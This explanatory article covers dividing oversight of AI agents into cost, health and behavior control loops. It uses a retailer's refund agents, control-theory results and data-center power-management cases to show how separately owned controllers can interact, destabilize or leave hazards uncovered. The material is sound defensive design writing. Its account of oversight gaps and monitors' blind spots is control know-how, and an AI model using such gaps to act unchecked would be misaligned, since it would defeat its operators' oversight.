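# Splitting AI Agent Oversight into Separate Control Loops for Cost, Infrastructure Health and Behavior

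## What it means to split oversight of an agent

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions as well as writing text. Its operator has at least three things to monitor: what the agent costs, whether the computers and services it depends on are working, and what it does to customers, accounts and records. One way to organize this oversight is to assign each to a separate controller and let no two controllers adjust the same setting. This makes responsibilities clear, but all three controllers still act on the same agent, so a sensible change by one can worsen the measurements another tracks.

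In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is any program the model can call, such as an order search or a payment service. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, break the loop into steps. The model plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, observes the result and starts again. The software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back as input. The harness is a natural place to attach controls because it can also hold an action until someone approves it.

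Suppose a retailer runs a fleet of customer-service agents. Each one reads a customer's message, looks up the order, follows a written procedure and can pay a refund up to a limit without approval. This is close to current practice. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that customer-facing agents typically had narrow jobs, a procedure handbook and strict guardrails. The retailer's agents have somewhat more power than those agents because they can pay refunds.

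### Three loops around one agent

A control loop measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. *Controllers*, a documentation page for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines, explains the idea with a thermostat. The room temperature is the measurement, the temperature set on the dial is the target, the thermostat is the controller, and the heater's switch is the lever, which is what the controller can change. A person can also be the controller.

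In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, writes that any controller needs four things: a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of how the process responds. A thermostat's crude model is that turning on the heater warms the room, and this model fails when the heater has run out of fuel.

For the retailer's fleet, the three loops might look like this:

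| Loop | What it measures | Levers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost loop | Model charges per hour; tokens per resolved case | Daily spending cap; choice of model; amount of conversation history the agent resends each turn |
| Health loop | Time to reply; share of tool calls that end in an error | Number of agent copies running; retry limit for failed calls; time an agent waits before abandoning a call |
| Behavior loop | Share of sampled refunds that break policy; attempts to open an account unrelated to the conversation | Access to the refund tool; largest refund an agent may pay alone; pause switch for each agent |

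A token is a fragment of text, and vendors usually bill for model use by the token. Each measurement also needs a target, such as replies within ten seconds or fewer than one bad refund in a thousand.

Health and behavior need separate measurements because either can go wrong while the other looks fine. The blogger seanplusplus (2026), in *Three Control Planes for Agentic Systems*, notes that the most important failures in agent systems are often bad decisions made while the infrastructure is working normally. For example, an agent can refund the wrong person while every server is up. Bain's *Agentic AI Governance Risk and Controls for Business Leaders* likewise advises companies to design controls on an agent's resources separately from controls on its actions. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, makes a similar division using components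 that the agent cannot change: a resource governor limits computing, time, tokens and money, a policy engine decides which actions are allowed, and a credential broker grants short-lived access. Yang's paper is a design proposal with no implementation.

### Who may move which lever

Let *L* be the set of nine levers in the table, and let *C* be the set of controllers {cost, health, behavior}. Disjoint authority is a function *f* from *L* to *C* that assigns each lever exactly one controller, with the rule that only *f*(ℓ) may change the lever ℓ. For example, *f*(retry limit) = health, so the cost controller may not change the retry limit, no matter how high the bill is.

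The function *f* divides control of the levers among the loops, but a lever in one loop can still affect what another loop measures. Each measured quantity can be written as *m* = *g*(ℓ₁, …, ℓ₉, *d*), where *d* stands for outside influences, such as a rush of complaints about a faulty product. The function *f* does not limit which levers appear in *g*. For example, tokens per resolved case depend on how much history the agent resends (a cost lever), the retry limit (a health lever) and the refund ceiling (a behavior lever), since a lower ceiling can draw customers into longer arguments.

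The health controller can raise costs considerably by changing only its own setting, the retry limit. According to an article from O'Reilly, a technical publisher, each retry resends the whole transcript so far, along with the record of the failure. Suppose a conversation has reached 6,000 tokens when the payment service stops answering. Not counting the failure records, the agent sends up to 12,000 tokens at that step if one retry is allowed and up to 30,000 if four are allowed. Raising the limit from one to four can therefore make that step two and a half times as expensive.

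A second, less obvious limit is that the function covers only the levers somebody thought to list. The wording of the refund procedure probably affects what agents do as much as the refund ceiling does, and a vendor's update to the underlying model may affect it more. If neither is in *L*, the fleet's behavior can change overnight even when authority over the nine listed levers is disjoint.

### One refund under three arrangements

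Disjoint authority is different from separation of duties and from a setup in which several controllers can each stop the agent. The three are easy to confuse because they all involve more than one controller, but each would handle the same refund request differently. Suppose a customer asks for $240 back on a coffee machine that arrived broken.

Under disjoint authority, the behavior controller had already set the refund ceiling at $300. The agent has access to the refund tool and $240 is under the ceiling, so the agent pays. The cost controller chose the model that read the complaint, and the health controller kept the payment service reachable. Neither has authority over the refund. If the ceiling should have been $100, only the behavior controller may correct it, and no second party reviews this payment.

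Separation of duties requires more than one party for a single sensitive action, so that nobody can both propose and approve it. Here the agent proposes the refund and waits for a clerk or an independent program to approve it, so one compromised party can't pay itself. The rule is meant to reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion", in the US standards institute's wording as given in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, applies the rule to agents and adds that the reviewer needs a different task or independent information, because running the same prompt twice can preserve the same blind spot.

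With overlapping protection, any controller may stop the agent, so the refund goes through only if none of them blocks it. The health controller might block it because the payment service is timing out and a first attempt may already have gone through. The behavior controller might block it because the photograph shows a different machine. The cost controller might block it because the conversation has run to sixty turns, which is unusual for a complaint about a broken coffee machine. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, AgentBound, in which three authorities check each proposed action independently. One checks the agent's permissions, another the owner's rules, and the third what the action would change on the target system. A further component resolves disagreements conservatively.

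A refund that needs approval waits until the approver responds, whereas one that a controller can only stop is paid unless the controller intervenes. The two arrangements therefore lead to different mistakes at different rates. The choice between them also depends on urgency. Under the standards institute's guidance on two-person approval, reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, organizations should consider the risk of requiring such approval where an immediate response is necessary. Requiring two signatures may be sensible for paying a refund but would be a poor idea for halting a runaway agent.

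The retailer can let any of the three controllers stop the agent, and still keep their authority disjoint, by giving each controller its own switch. The agent runs only while all three switches are on. Each switch has one owner, so the definition holds. The drawback is that restarting the agent requires all three controllers, so one with a faulty sensor can keep the whole fleet idle.

### Conflicts and gaps

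The standard names for conflicts between controllers come from the O-RAN Alliance, a mobile-network industry body, which classifies conflicts between control applications as direct, indirect or implicit.

In a direct conflict, two controllers set the same lever to different values. If the health and cost controllers can both set the number of agent copies, the health controller might raise it to 40 because replies are slow, the cost controller might cut it to 20 because of the bill, and the number could keep swinging back and forth. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) represents controllers, levers and measurements as a graph, in which a direct conflict is a lever with arrows coming in from two controllers. Disjoint authority rules this out because it assigns each lever to exactly one controller, so each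 lever can have only one such arrow.

It does nothing about the other arrows, which run from levers to measurements. In an indirect conflict, two controllers move different levers, and one disturbs the quantity the other is meant to hold steady. For example, when the health controller raises the retry limit to get refunds through a slow payment service, tokens per case rise, and the cost controller then trims the conversation history.

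An implicit conflict is a harmful interaction that can't be identified from the design and appears only in operation. Suppose the trimmed history drops the record of the customer's refund. When the customer writes again, the agent finds no sign of the first payment and issues a second. Each refund is under the ceiling, so the ceiling doesn't prevent the double payment, and nobody designing the history limit was thinking about that risk. Once an engineer traces and documents the cause, the interaction becomes an indirect conflict that the next design review can look for.

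Sources use these last two terms differently. Sharma and colleagues call a conflict indirect when two levers act on one measurement, and implicit when one lever alters another. *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025) describes implicit conflicts as decisions "clashing in non-obvious ways", which is closer to the double refund.

A gap is a hazard that no controller has the responsibility, information or means to handle. Suppose word spreads online that the retailer's agents pay any claim under $300. Thousands of small refunds follow, each within the rules. The behavior controller checks refunds one at a time, and the cost controller tracks only what the company pays for its models. Refunds are recorded in a different ledger, and nobody measures their daily total. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*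 describes a milder gap of this kind, in which five agents each keep to a limit of one contact a day and one customer receives five messages.

Leveson's four conditions are a decent test for gaps. For each hazard, someone must be able to name a single controller that has the goal, the observations, the model and a way to act. In the refund rush, the behavior controller could lower the ceiling, but it has neither the goal nor the figure that would prompt it to.

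### The case for splitting

The simplest argument for splitting oversight is clear ownership. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party answerable for each agent, the process it carries out and the guardrails around it. If a refund ceiling has one owner, people know whom to call when it turns out to be wrong. There is also some evidence that shared control is itself dangerous. Leveson cites a steel industry study in which 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where activities overlapped, although these made up a small share of all areas.

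Splitting also limits how much a single failure disrupts. Kubernetes is designed to use many simple controllers rather than one interlinked set because controllers can fail. If the retailer's cost controller crashes, the refund checks keep running, whereas a crash in a single program that did everything would stop them too.

The third argument is that a controller in charge of both the budget and the safety rules can save money by accepting more risk, perhaps without anyone noticing. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design that routes requests by policy, trust, cost, latency and reliability together. Routing can then draw on more information, but if the router's builders combine those factors into one score, a low enough price can make up for a worse fit with policy.

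Human oversight can have the same conflict between cost and safety, as it did at NASA. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a space shuttle and its crew of seven, describes decades in which NASA's safety offices got their funding from the programs they were supposed to oversee. In 1999, a review team had warned that "the desire to reduce costs" was eroding the shuttle program's ability to manage risk. The board wanted an independent engineering authority with "no connection to or responsibility for schedule and program cost," as quoted by Spaceflight Now.

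That history suggests that dividing the levers is not enough. The safety offices were separate bodies, but financial pressure still affected them. If the retailer's behavior controller uses a language model to review refunds, and the daily spending cap covers that model's charges, the cost controller can stop the reviews without using any behavior lever.

### The case against

Each controller monitors only part of what the agent does. O'Reilly's *The Meter Was Always Running* describes a monitoring setup that shows 10,000 successful calls but not the one loop that ran 15 turns when it should have run three. The health controller records that loop as a series of successful calls, and the cost controller records a negligible addition to the hourly bill. The loop may be the clearest sign all day that an agent is confused or that a customer is manipulating it, but the behavior controller doesn't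 measure turn counts.

Each loop's partial view matters more because the loops affect one another. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) argues that actions can clash or compound even when each was approved separately, and control engineers know that two loops can be stable separately but unstable together. Leveson makes the more general point that safety is a property of a whole system, so a valve can't be judged safe without considering the plant around it. By the same reasoning, no one can judge whether a retry limit of four is safe without knowing how the cost controller will respond.

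Splitting oversight can also leave hazards that no controller is responsible for. Leveson distinguishes overlap areas, where two controllers act on the same process, from boundary areas, where separately controlled processes meet. Splitting authority removes overlaps by creating boundaries. At one iron and steel plant, a signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace broke and stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to fix it. Before the loss of a Milstar satellite, every group involved in testing assumed that another group had tested the software with the actual data tape. The Columbia board also listed a "lack of integrated management across program elements" among the organizational causes of the accident.

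Much of the disagreement is about how well anyone can map the interactions in advance. Leveson notes that studying parts separately works when no feedback loops connect them and engineers can examine their interactions pair by pair. A fleet nearly meets these conditions if its levers mostly affect their own loop's measurements, and a simple split should work well for it. The retailer's fleet does not come close to meeting them, because one retry limit leads to a double refund through a history setting.

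Critics of a pure split usually still want more than one controller. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* has agents negotiate with the others they directly depend on, and requires a separate authority to approve whatever they agree. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) keeps specialist agents for computing, power, cooling and network routing, but lets them only propose changes. A coordination tier checks whether the combined proposals satisfy every constraint at once, and a detailed simulation of the physical plant tests the result before anything changes. For the retailer, such a tier could reject a higher retry limit that would break the spending cap, but it could not have caught the double refund unless someone had already specified that conversation history matters to payments.

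## Two stable loops that fail together: a worked example

The retailer's table gave the choice of model to the cost controller and the retry limit to the health controller. Each controller can work well by itself, but in an example with a few made-up numbers, the two together push the fleet further from both targets. Swapping the two settings between the controllers fixes the problem.

Take two levers, model size and number of retries, and two measurements, spending and success rate (the share of requests the agents complete). Count all four as departures from a normal day, so that −1 retries means one fewer than usual. Suppose that

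spending = 1 × size + 2 × retries

success = 2 × size + 1 × retries

These coefficients are fictional. They describe a fleet in which a larger model costs slightly more and completes many more requests, while retries are expensive and help less.

Each controller subtracts its measurement from its target once per round and moves its lever by half the difference. The moves add up, so a lever's position reflects every past error as well as the present one. Engineers call this integral control and like it because the lever keeps moving until the error is gone. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026) includes an integral term in a controller that steers a conversation to lower a visitor's resistance. In the paper's example, the error at the fourth turn is −0.34, barely changed from the third. The accumulated errors total −1.46 and contribute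 −0.292 to the correction, almost as much as the current error's −0.340.

### One pair of levers, two assignments

In the table's assignment, the cost controller sets size and the health controller sets retries. Each controller is stable alone, because its error halves every round if the other lever is held fixed. The retailer now wants to cut spending by 3 units without changing success. A model one unit larger with two fewer retries would achieve this, since spending would change by 1 − 4 = −3 and success by 2 − 2 = 0.

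The controllers move in the opposite direction. Spending is 3 above its new target, so the cost controller shrinks the model by 1.5, which lowers spending by 1.5 but also lowers success by 3. In the second round, the health controller adds 1.5 retries, which add 3 to spending, while the cost controller shrinks the model by another 0.75. Spending is now 0.75 higher than before the first cut, and success is still 3 below target.

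If the retailer swaps the two controllers' levers, the cost controller removes 1.5 retries and hits its target in the first round. Success falls by 1.5, so the health controller enlarges the model by 0.75, which restores success and adds 0.75 to spending. The corrections keep shrinking in later rounds.

| Round | Spending (cost sets size) | Success (health sets retries) | Spending (cost sets retries) | Success (health sets size) |
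|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.50 | −3.00 | −3.00 | −1.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −3.00 | −2.25 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.88 | −5.25 | −3.00 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 4.69 | −7.50 | −2.81 | 0.00 |

In both cases, no lever is shared between controllers, so the difference comes entirely from which controller holds which lever. The coefficients form a matrix with one row per controller and each controller's own lever on the diagonal. The table's assignment gives rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), with eigenvalues 3 and −1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a change in a particular direction. Raising both levers by one unit raises both measurements by 3. Raising size by one and cutting retries by one lowers spending by 1 and raises success by 1, so each measurement moves in the opposite direction from its controller's lever, although each controller is designed on the assumption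 that they move together.

Since each controller corrects half its error, every round multiplies a deviation with eigenvalue μ by 1 − μ/2. For μ = 3 the factor is −0.5, so the deviation dies out. For μ = −1 the factor is 1.5, so the deviation grows by half each round. After the exchange, the rows are (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the eigenvalues are 3 and 1. The factors are then −0.5 and 0.5, so both deviations die out.

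A real runaway would stop when a lever reached its limit, but spending would still be too high. Suppose the smallest available model is 4 units below the usual one. The cost controller gets stuck there, and the health controller keeps adding retries until success recovers, which takes 8 retries. Spending settles 12 units above normal, with the cost controller still trying to switch to a smaller model. If it keeps accumulating error while stuck, it will also respond late when conditions improve, a problem engineers call windup. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) compares this to an agent whose context fills with failed attempts until it goes into retry storms, and suggests trimming the failures from the context.

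The example resembles documented control problems. *Interaction*, a textbook chapter by the control engineers Åström and Hägglund, analyzes a similar one with rows (1, 2) and (1, 1). As the second controller becomes more aggressive, the first grows sluggish and then unstable. Swapping the levers between the controllers removes most of the problem. *Numbers Beat Words* (2026) simulated a plant of four connected tanks with two pumps. Tuning each loop separately scored 28.6, compared with 22.7 for no feedback at all (lower is better). Engineers have also measured interference between controllers inside servers.

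### Bristol's relative gain array

*On a new measure of interaction for multivariable process control* (Bristol, 1966) gives a simple test for spotting a bad assignment before switching it on. The test measures how much one lever moves one measurement when the other controllers are off, then how much it does so when they hold their own measurements perfectly on target. The ratio of the first to the second is the relative gain.

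For size and spending, the effect with the health controller off is 1. With it on, one more unit of size raises success by 2, so the health controller removes two retries and saves 4. The net effect on spending is 1 − 4 = −3, and the relative gain is 1/(−3) = −1/3. For retries and spending, the effect with the other controller off is 2. With it on, an extra retry lets the health controller shrink the model by half a unit, so the net effect is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the relative gain is 2/1.5 = 4/3. The full array is:

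| | Size | Retries |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | −1/3 | 4/3 |
| Success | 4/3 | −1/3 |

Every row and column sums to 1. Bristol recommended pairing levers and measurements whose relative gains are close to 1 and avoiding pairs with negative ones. A negative value means that turning on the other controller reverses the lever's effect. Grosdidier (1986) noted that the array was widely accepted despite its empirical basis, and derived rigorous links between it and stability.

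*Multivariable Feedback Control* (Skogestad and Postlethwaite, 2005) gives one such result. If every controller uses integral control and one pairing has a negative relative gain, then at least one of these is true: the whole system is unstable, that loop is unstable by itself, or the rest of the system becomes unstable when that loop drops out. Each of the retailer's two loops is stable alone, so the two must be unstable when they run together.

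One counterintuitive fix is to reverse the cost controller's rule, so that it switches to a *bigger* model whenever spending is too high. This could work if the corrections are gentle enough, because the health controller then removes retries. But if the health controller crashes, every overspend triggers a larger model, which raises spending further. The fix therefore gives up the protection against a single crash that splitting the controllers was meant to provide.

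With three controllers, there may be no safe way to assign levers to measurements. Skogestad and Postlethwaite give a three-lever example in which two of the measurements have a positive relative gain with only one lever, the same lever for both.

*A New Measure of Process Interaction in Time Domain Dynamics* (2013) points out that Bristol defined the array for a linearized process that does not change over time. The original form also ignores delay, because it compares effects after everything has settled. Skogestad and Postlethwaite describe a pressurized vessel where, based on the settled values, the liquid valve should control the liquid level. That assignment works best with a delay of one second, but the opposite assignment works better with a delay of about five seconds.

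The array also misses one-way effects. If one loop's lever strongly disturbs another loop's measurement but there is no effect in the other direction, every diagonal pairing still scores a perfect 1. In one of the textbook's examples, a lever moves the other loop's measurement five times as much as its own, yet the array shows no interaction. A history limit that causes double refunds could pass the test for the same reason.

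### Separation by speed

Even with the right assignment, the two loops can be unstable together if the controllers correct too much at once. If each controller corrects 80 percent of its error per round instead of half, each loop is still stable alone, but together they overshoot, and the swings grow by 40 percent every round.

The standard remedy is to make one loop much slower than the other. If the health controller corrects 16 percent of its error per round while the cost controller still corrects 80 percent, the pair is stable again, because the fast controller has nearly finished reacting before the slow one moves much. Skogestad and Postlethwaite suggest that the response times differ by a factor of about five or more.

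Slowing a controller can't stabilize the bad assignment. If the controllers correct fractions *k*₁ and *k*₂ of their errors, the product of the eigenvalues that govern each round is −3*k*₁*k*₂. This is negative for any positive *k*₁ and *k*₂, so one direction always grows, and a slower controller only makes it grow more slowly.

In large plants, engineers usually stack the loops so that the slow one sets the fast one's target. A chemical plant may have controllers that react in seconds, supervisors that adjust their targets over minutes, and optimizers that run hourly or daily. The retailer could do this by letting the health controller adjust retries every minute while the cost controller revises the success target once a day. But the cost controller would then affect service quality, and the retailer may have split the loops to prevent that. The slow loop would also depend on the fast one: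 if the health controller failed, the cost controller's changes to the target would have no effect.

In *The Agentic Company OS*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) describe company agents with an action loop that runs in seconds, a skill loop that runs in days and a policy loop that runs in weeks or months. They worry that the loops will drift apart, so that a correction in one never reaches the others. They propose, as a hypothesis to test, that all three loops read and write the same documents.

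### When the controllers know different things

The problems so far came from dividing the levers among the controllers. Dividing information among them can be worse, because some problems then become impossible to fix, whatever each controller does.

Wang and Davison (1973), in *On the stabilization of decentralized control systems*, asked when separate controllers, each with access to only some of a system's measurements, can stabilize it. A linear system has modes, which are patterns of change that grow or fade at their own rates. Let the matrix *A* describe how the system evolves, *B*ᵢ what controller *i* can move, and *C*ᵢ what it can measure. A fixed mode is an eigenvalue of *A* + Σ *B*ᵢ*K*ᵢ*C*ᵢ that stays the same whatever the controllers' settings *K*ᵢ. Separate controllers can stabilize the system if and only if all its fixed modes fade on their own. Alavian and Rotkowitz (2014),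 in *Stabilizing Decentralized Systems with Arbitrary Information Structure*, explain that local controllers cannot move a fixed mode even if they have memory, but can move all the other modes as close as desired to chosen values.

The refund rush from earlier can be a fixed mode. Suppose fraudulent claims multiply from day to day, and the growth shows up only in the refund ledger, which the cost controller now receives and the behavior controller doesn't. Only the behavior controller can lower the refund ceiling, so no rule that either follows alone will stop the growth. A single controller that received the ledger and set the ceiling could easily stop it. So could the existing two if the retailer also sent the ledger to the behavior controller, without changing what each controller can adjust.

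The condition is stricter when the levers have limits. Saberi, Stoorvogel and Sannuti show in *Decentralized control with input saturation* that stabilizing such a system from any reasonable starting point also requires that it have no modes that grow exponentially without control. Every agent lever has a limit, so a refund rush that has gone on long enough may be impossible for any controller to bring under control.

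Even when separate controllers can do the job, finding the best rules for them can be hard. Hans Witsenhausen showed this in 1968 with a problem that has only two moves. The first controller measures a random number exactly and can shift it, but is penalized for doing so. The second receives a noisy measurement of the shifted number and tries to cancel that number. The system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the penalties are quadratic. Under these conditions, a single controller with full memory does best with a linear rule.

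Here a linear rule can do badly. Suppose the number typically lies about 5 from zero, the noise is about 1, and the penalty for shifting the number is 0.04 times the square of the distance. The best linear rules give an average total penalty of about 0.96. If the first controller instead moves every positive number to 5 and every negative one to −5, the average is about 0.40. The second controller can then easily distinguish the two values, so the first controller's move also acts as a message. For the retailer, a cost controller's changes similarly carry information about conditions the other controllers can't measure, and tuning each controller as if the others were background noise discards that information.

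### What control-theoretic papers on agents establish

Existing theorems about agents rest on assumptions nobody has checked for language models. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) studies an agent that adjusts its own settings, switches between strategies and takes time to think. It proves that the system settles if its natural rate of recovery exceeds the sum of several penalties, including one for fast adaptation, one for delay and one for frequent switching. In a small simulation, the recovery rate was 0.609 and the penalties were 0.120, 0.075 and 0.197, which left a margin of 0.217, and the system settled. With faster adaptation, longer delay and more switching, the margin was −4.662 and the system diverged.

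If the retailer's fleet behaves similarly, a cost controller that keeps switching models and a health controller that lengthens waiting times reduce the same margin, and each can stay within its own limits while the total is too high. Eslami and Yu note that when different agents control these quantities, no single agent can generally verify the condition alone. They suggest a shared budget or a supervisor. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for stability, so a system that violates it may still be stable. They tested it on simulated systems with only a few variables and leave open how to estimate the constants for a language model.

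Du and Chan are similarly cautious. In their survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), the language model is a slow supervisor that adjusts goals and limits, while a fast conventional controller keeps the physical system stable. If the fast loop tolerates disturbances and the model's errors are bounded in probability, the combined system should stay within a range that widens with those errors and with the time between calls to the model. They call this a "design template, not a theorem" and name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. Telukunta and colleagues claim more broadly that safe operation in their CASE framework depends on all its layers jointly. This fits the two-lever example, but they argue for it mostly by analogy and composite scenarios.

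Some evidence also favors using a single controller. *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System* (2025) trained one small model to decide when to consult a stronger one, with instructions that set a low or high budget. The resulting system beat the small model working alone on all four test sets when the budget was low, and beat the stronger model on three of them when it was high. This matches a general result in Skogestad and Postlethwaite that a central controller can always outperform separate ones, provided someone builds and maintains a detailed enough model of the system. But the experiment covers only answering problems within a budget, so it doesn't test whether one controller can be trusted with both the budget and the safety rules.

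### How well a linear model fits an agent

The two-lever example, Bristol's array and the fixed-mode theorem all assume a linear system. *RAudit* (2026) uses a classical controller to correct a language model's reasoning. It acknowledges that agents are not linear and that their behavior changes over time, but reports that the controller still works.

In *A Stochastic Differential Equation Framework for Multi-Objective LLM Interactions* (2025), Shukla and Joshi fitted a linear model to data from 400 sessions in which GPT-4 repeatedly revised code. They scored each version for security, efficiency and functionality. The model explained between 50 and 74 percent of the variation, depending on the prompting strategy. That would be good enough to show whether a change raises or lowers a score, but poor for making fine adjustments.

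The fit was worst for the strategy that asked for more features, where the security score fell to zero. Shukla and Joshi attribute the poor fit to eigenvalues near zero, but they report a rate of 1.29 for that strategy, which by their own definition puts every eigenvalue well below zero. They also suspect a measurement artifact, since the scores came from simple pattern checks on the code. They varied the prompts, so their numbers can't replace the fictional coefficients for model size and retries.

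A bigger difficulty is that the coefficients may change with the task. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) ran the same model in two loops. The text converged when the model repeatedly paraphrased its own output, but wandered without settling when the model negated its output each time. Any single linear model fitted to both loops would be wrong about at least one of them.

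Processor designers handle a milder version of this by dividing the operating range. Donyanavard, Rahmani and colleagues (2020), in *Intelligent Management of Mobile Systems through Computational Self-Awareness*, controlled a mobile chip's power by changing its clock speed. A controller built on one linear model of the full range had a mean squared error of 0.013. One built for a narrower range had an error of 0.003 and settled in 40 milliseconds instead of 100. They used gain scheduling, which stores separate settings for each range and switches between them. The retailer could do the same for ordinary days and sale days if it knew the boundary between them.

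Changing coefficients can also reverse which assignment is safe. Suppose a vendor raises its prices, so that a unit of model size adds 5 to spending instead of 1. The relative gain for size and spending becomes 5, and the one for retries and spending becomes −4. The assignment that worked is now unstable, even though the controllers haven't changed. The reversal happens when the coefficient for size's effect on spending passes 4, because the product of the table assignment's diagonal coefficients then exceeds the product of the other two. The retailer can check for this by changing one lever slightly at a time and recording the effect on both measurements, and it should repeat the check after every change of price or model. The estimates only need to be accurate enough to show which product is larger.

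## Power managers in data centers

Data-center engineers encountered harmful interactions between controllers long before anyone ran fleets of AI agents. Their servers run several programs that save electricity or keep response times acceptable, and each program uses its own measurement and its own criterion for a good setting. Heo, Henriksson and colleagues (2007) warned in *Integrating Adaptive Components* that combining such programs can make a system perform worse. Abdelzaher, a co-author of that paper, gives the example of a web server with two policies in the lecture slides *Energy Management and Adaptive Behavior* (2008).

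The first policy saves electricity by lowering the processor's clock speed when the load is light. The second, called admission control, protects response times by turning away some new requests when delays grow. Each policy has one lever and neither touches the other's. On a quiet night they interact as follows:

1. The processor is mostly idle, so the speed policy lowers the clock.
2. Each request takes longer on the slower processor.
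3. Admission control responds to the longer delay by admitting fewer requests.
4. The processor has even less to do, so the speed policy lowers the clock again.

The server refuses customers while it has spare capacity. Admission control depends on the assumption that long delays mean too many requests, and the speed policy makes that assumption false.

The same cycle can occur without admission control. Kansal, Liu and colleagues (2009), in *Semantic-less Coordination of Power Management and Application Performance*, describe an application whose customers leave because a slower processor lengthens each transaction. Their departure lowers utilization, which causes the processor to be slowed further. The application's owners may then rent more servers to restore performance, so a policy meant to save energy can increase energy use.

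### Multiplying signs around a loop

An adaptation graph is a way to find such cycles on paper. Each node is a lever or a measurement, and each arrow is an effect of one on another, through either the hardware or a policy. An arrow gets a plus sign if the two quantities move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. The sign of a cycle is the product of the signs of its arrows. A negative cycle counteracts a disturbance, while a positive one reinforces it.

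The web server's cycle has four arrows:

| Effect | Cause | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Higher utilization raises clock speed | Speed policy | + |
| Higher clock speed lowers delay | Hardware | − |
| Higher delay lowers admitted requests | Admission control | − |
| More admitted requests raise utilization | Workload | + |

The cycle is positive because its two minus signs cancel. Each policy's own cycle is negative; in admission control, higher delay lowers admissions (−), more admissions raise utilization (+), and higher utilization raises delay (+). Testing each policy alone would therefore miss the problem, because the positive cycle requires one arrow from each policy.

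The graph requires only the direction of each effect, so an operator of agents could draw one before collecting the measurements that Bristol's array needs. But these directions don't show how strong a cycle is. As in the two-lever example, a disturbance keeps growing only if it comes back larger each time around the cycle. A weaker positive cycle amplifies the disturbance, but the effect then levels off.

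A graph with only negative cycles doesn't guarantee stability. Abdelzaher's second example combines a speed policy with one that turns machines on when delay rises and off when it falls. Every cycle is negative, but Abdelzaher still marks the pair as potentially unstable because both policies control the same delay.

Abdelzaher reports a test of this pair on 17 machines that ran an online-store benchmark in three tiers: web servers, application servers and a database. *Introduction to Control Theory And Its Application to Computing Systems*, by Abdelzaher, Diao and colleagues, also describes the case study and reports that under heavier load the two policies together used much more energy than either one alone. The speed policy slowed the processors, which increased delay, so the other policy turned on more machines.

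Many combinations of clock speed and machine count can meet the same delay target, which was 450 milliseconds in this test. Neither policy compares the combinations' energy use. Because each running machine draws some power regardless of its clock speed, meeting the target with many slow machines can use a lot of energy.

### One optimizer for both levers

Abdelzaher and colleagues solve this by giving both levers to one optimizer. They model a machine's power as *Af*ᵖ + *B*, where *f* is the clock speed, *p* is between 2.5 and 3, and *A* and *B* are constants fitted to measurements. If a tier has *m* machines and receives traffic λ, measured in clock cycles, its utilization is *U* = λ/(*mf*). Taking *p* = 3 and minimizing total power under a delay limit leads to a score for each tier:

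Γ = λ⁴(1 − *U*)² / (*m*³*U*⁴)

Up to a constant, a tier's score measures how much power the operator saves by accepting slightly more delay in that tier. At the best settings, all three tiers have the same score. If the scores differ, the operator can save power without increasing total delay by slowing the tier with the higher score and speeding up the one with the lower score. With equal traffic and numbers of machines, a tier at 50 percent utilization scores about 41 times as high as one at 80 percent.

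The power and delay models are only approximate, so a feedback loop makes small changes to clock speeds and machine counts to bring the scores closer together, choosing the changes that use the least energy. In the test, this approach used less power than the independent pair. It also replaces the separate loops with a single program that needs a model of every tier's traffic, power and delay.

### Five controllers and one clock

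Raghavendra, Ranganathan and colleagues studied five kinds of power controller that data centers could already buy in *No “Power” Struggles* (2008). Four worked by changing processor clock speed. The fifth, called the consolidation controller here, moved virtual machines (software computers that can run on any of the servers) onto fewer servers and turned off the empty ones.

| Controller | What it measures | Its lever when it works independently | Its lever in the coordinated design | Interval between decisions |
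|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency controller | Processor utilization | Clock speed | Clock speed | 1 |
| Server manager | One server's power | Clock speed | Efficiency controller's utilization target | 5 |
| Enclosure manager | Power of a chassis of servers | Clock speed | Servers' power budgets | 25 |
| Group manager | Power of a rack or data center | Clock speed | Budgets of chassis and servers | 50 |
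| Consolidation controller | Utilization of every virtual machine | Placement of virtual machines; server power switches | The same, within the power budgets | 500 |

When the controllers run independently, they conflict. If a busy server exceeds its power budget, the server manager lowers the processor's clock speed. The slower processor is then busier, so the efficiency controller raises the clock speed again and overwrites the safety setting.

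Raghavendra and colleagues call overlapping levers "the most insidious" of the problems they list, because the overlap can make the system behave incorrectly, not just inefficiently. When they ran the efficiency controller and the server manager without coordination on a server in their laboratory, the server went into thermal failover under sustained heavy load. Thermal failover is an emergency that occurs when a server exceeds its power budget long enough to overheat. This is good evidence for disjoint authority, although it comes from a simple prototype on a single machine.

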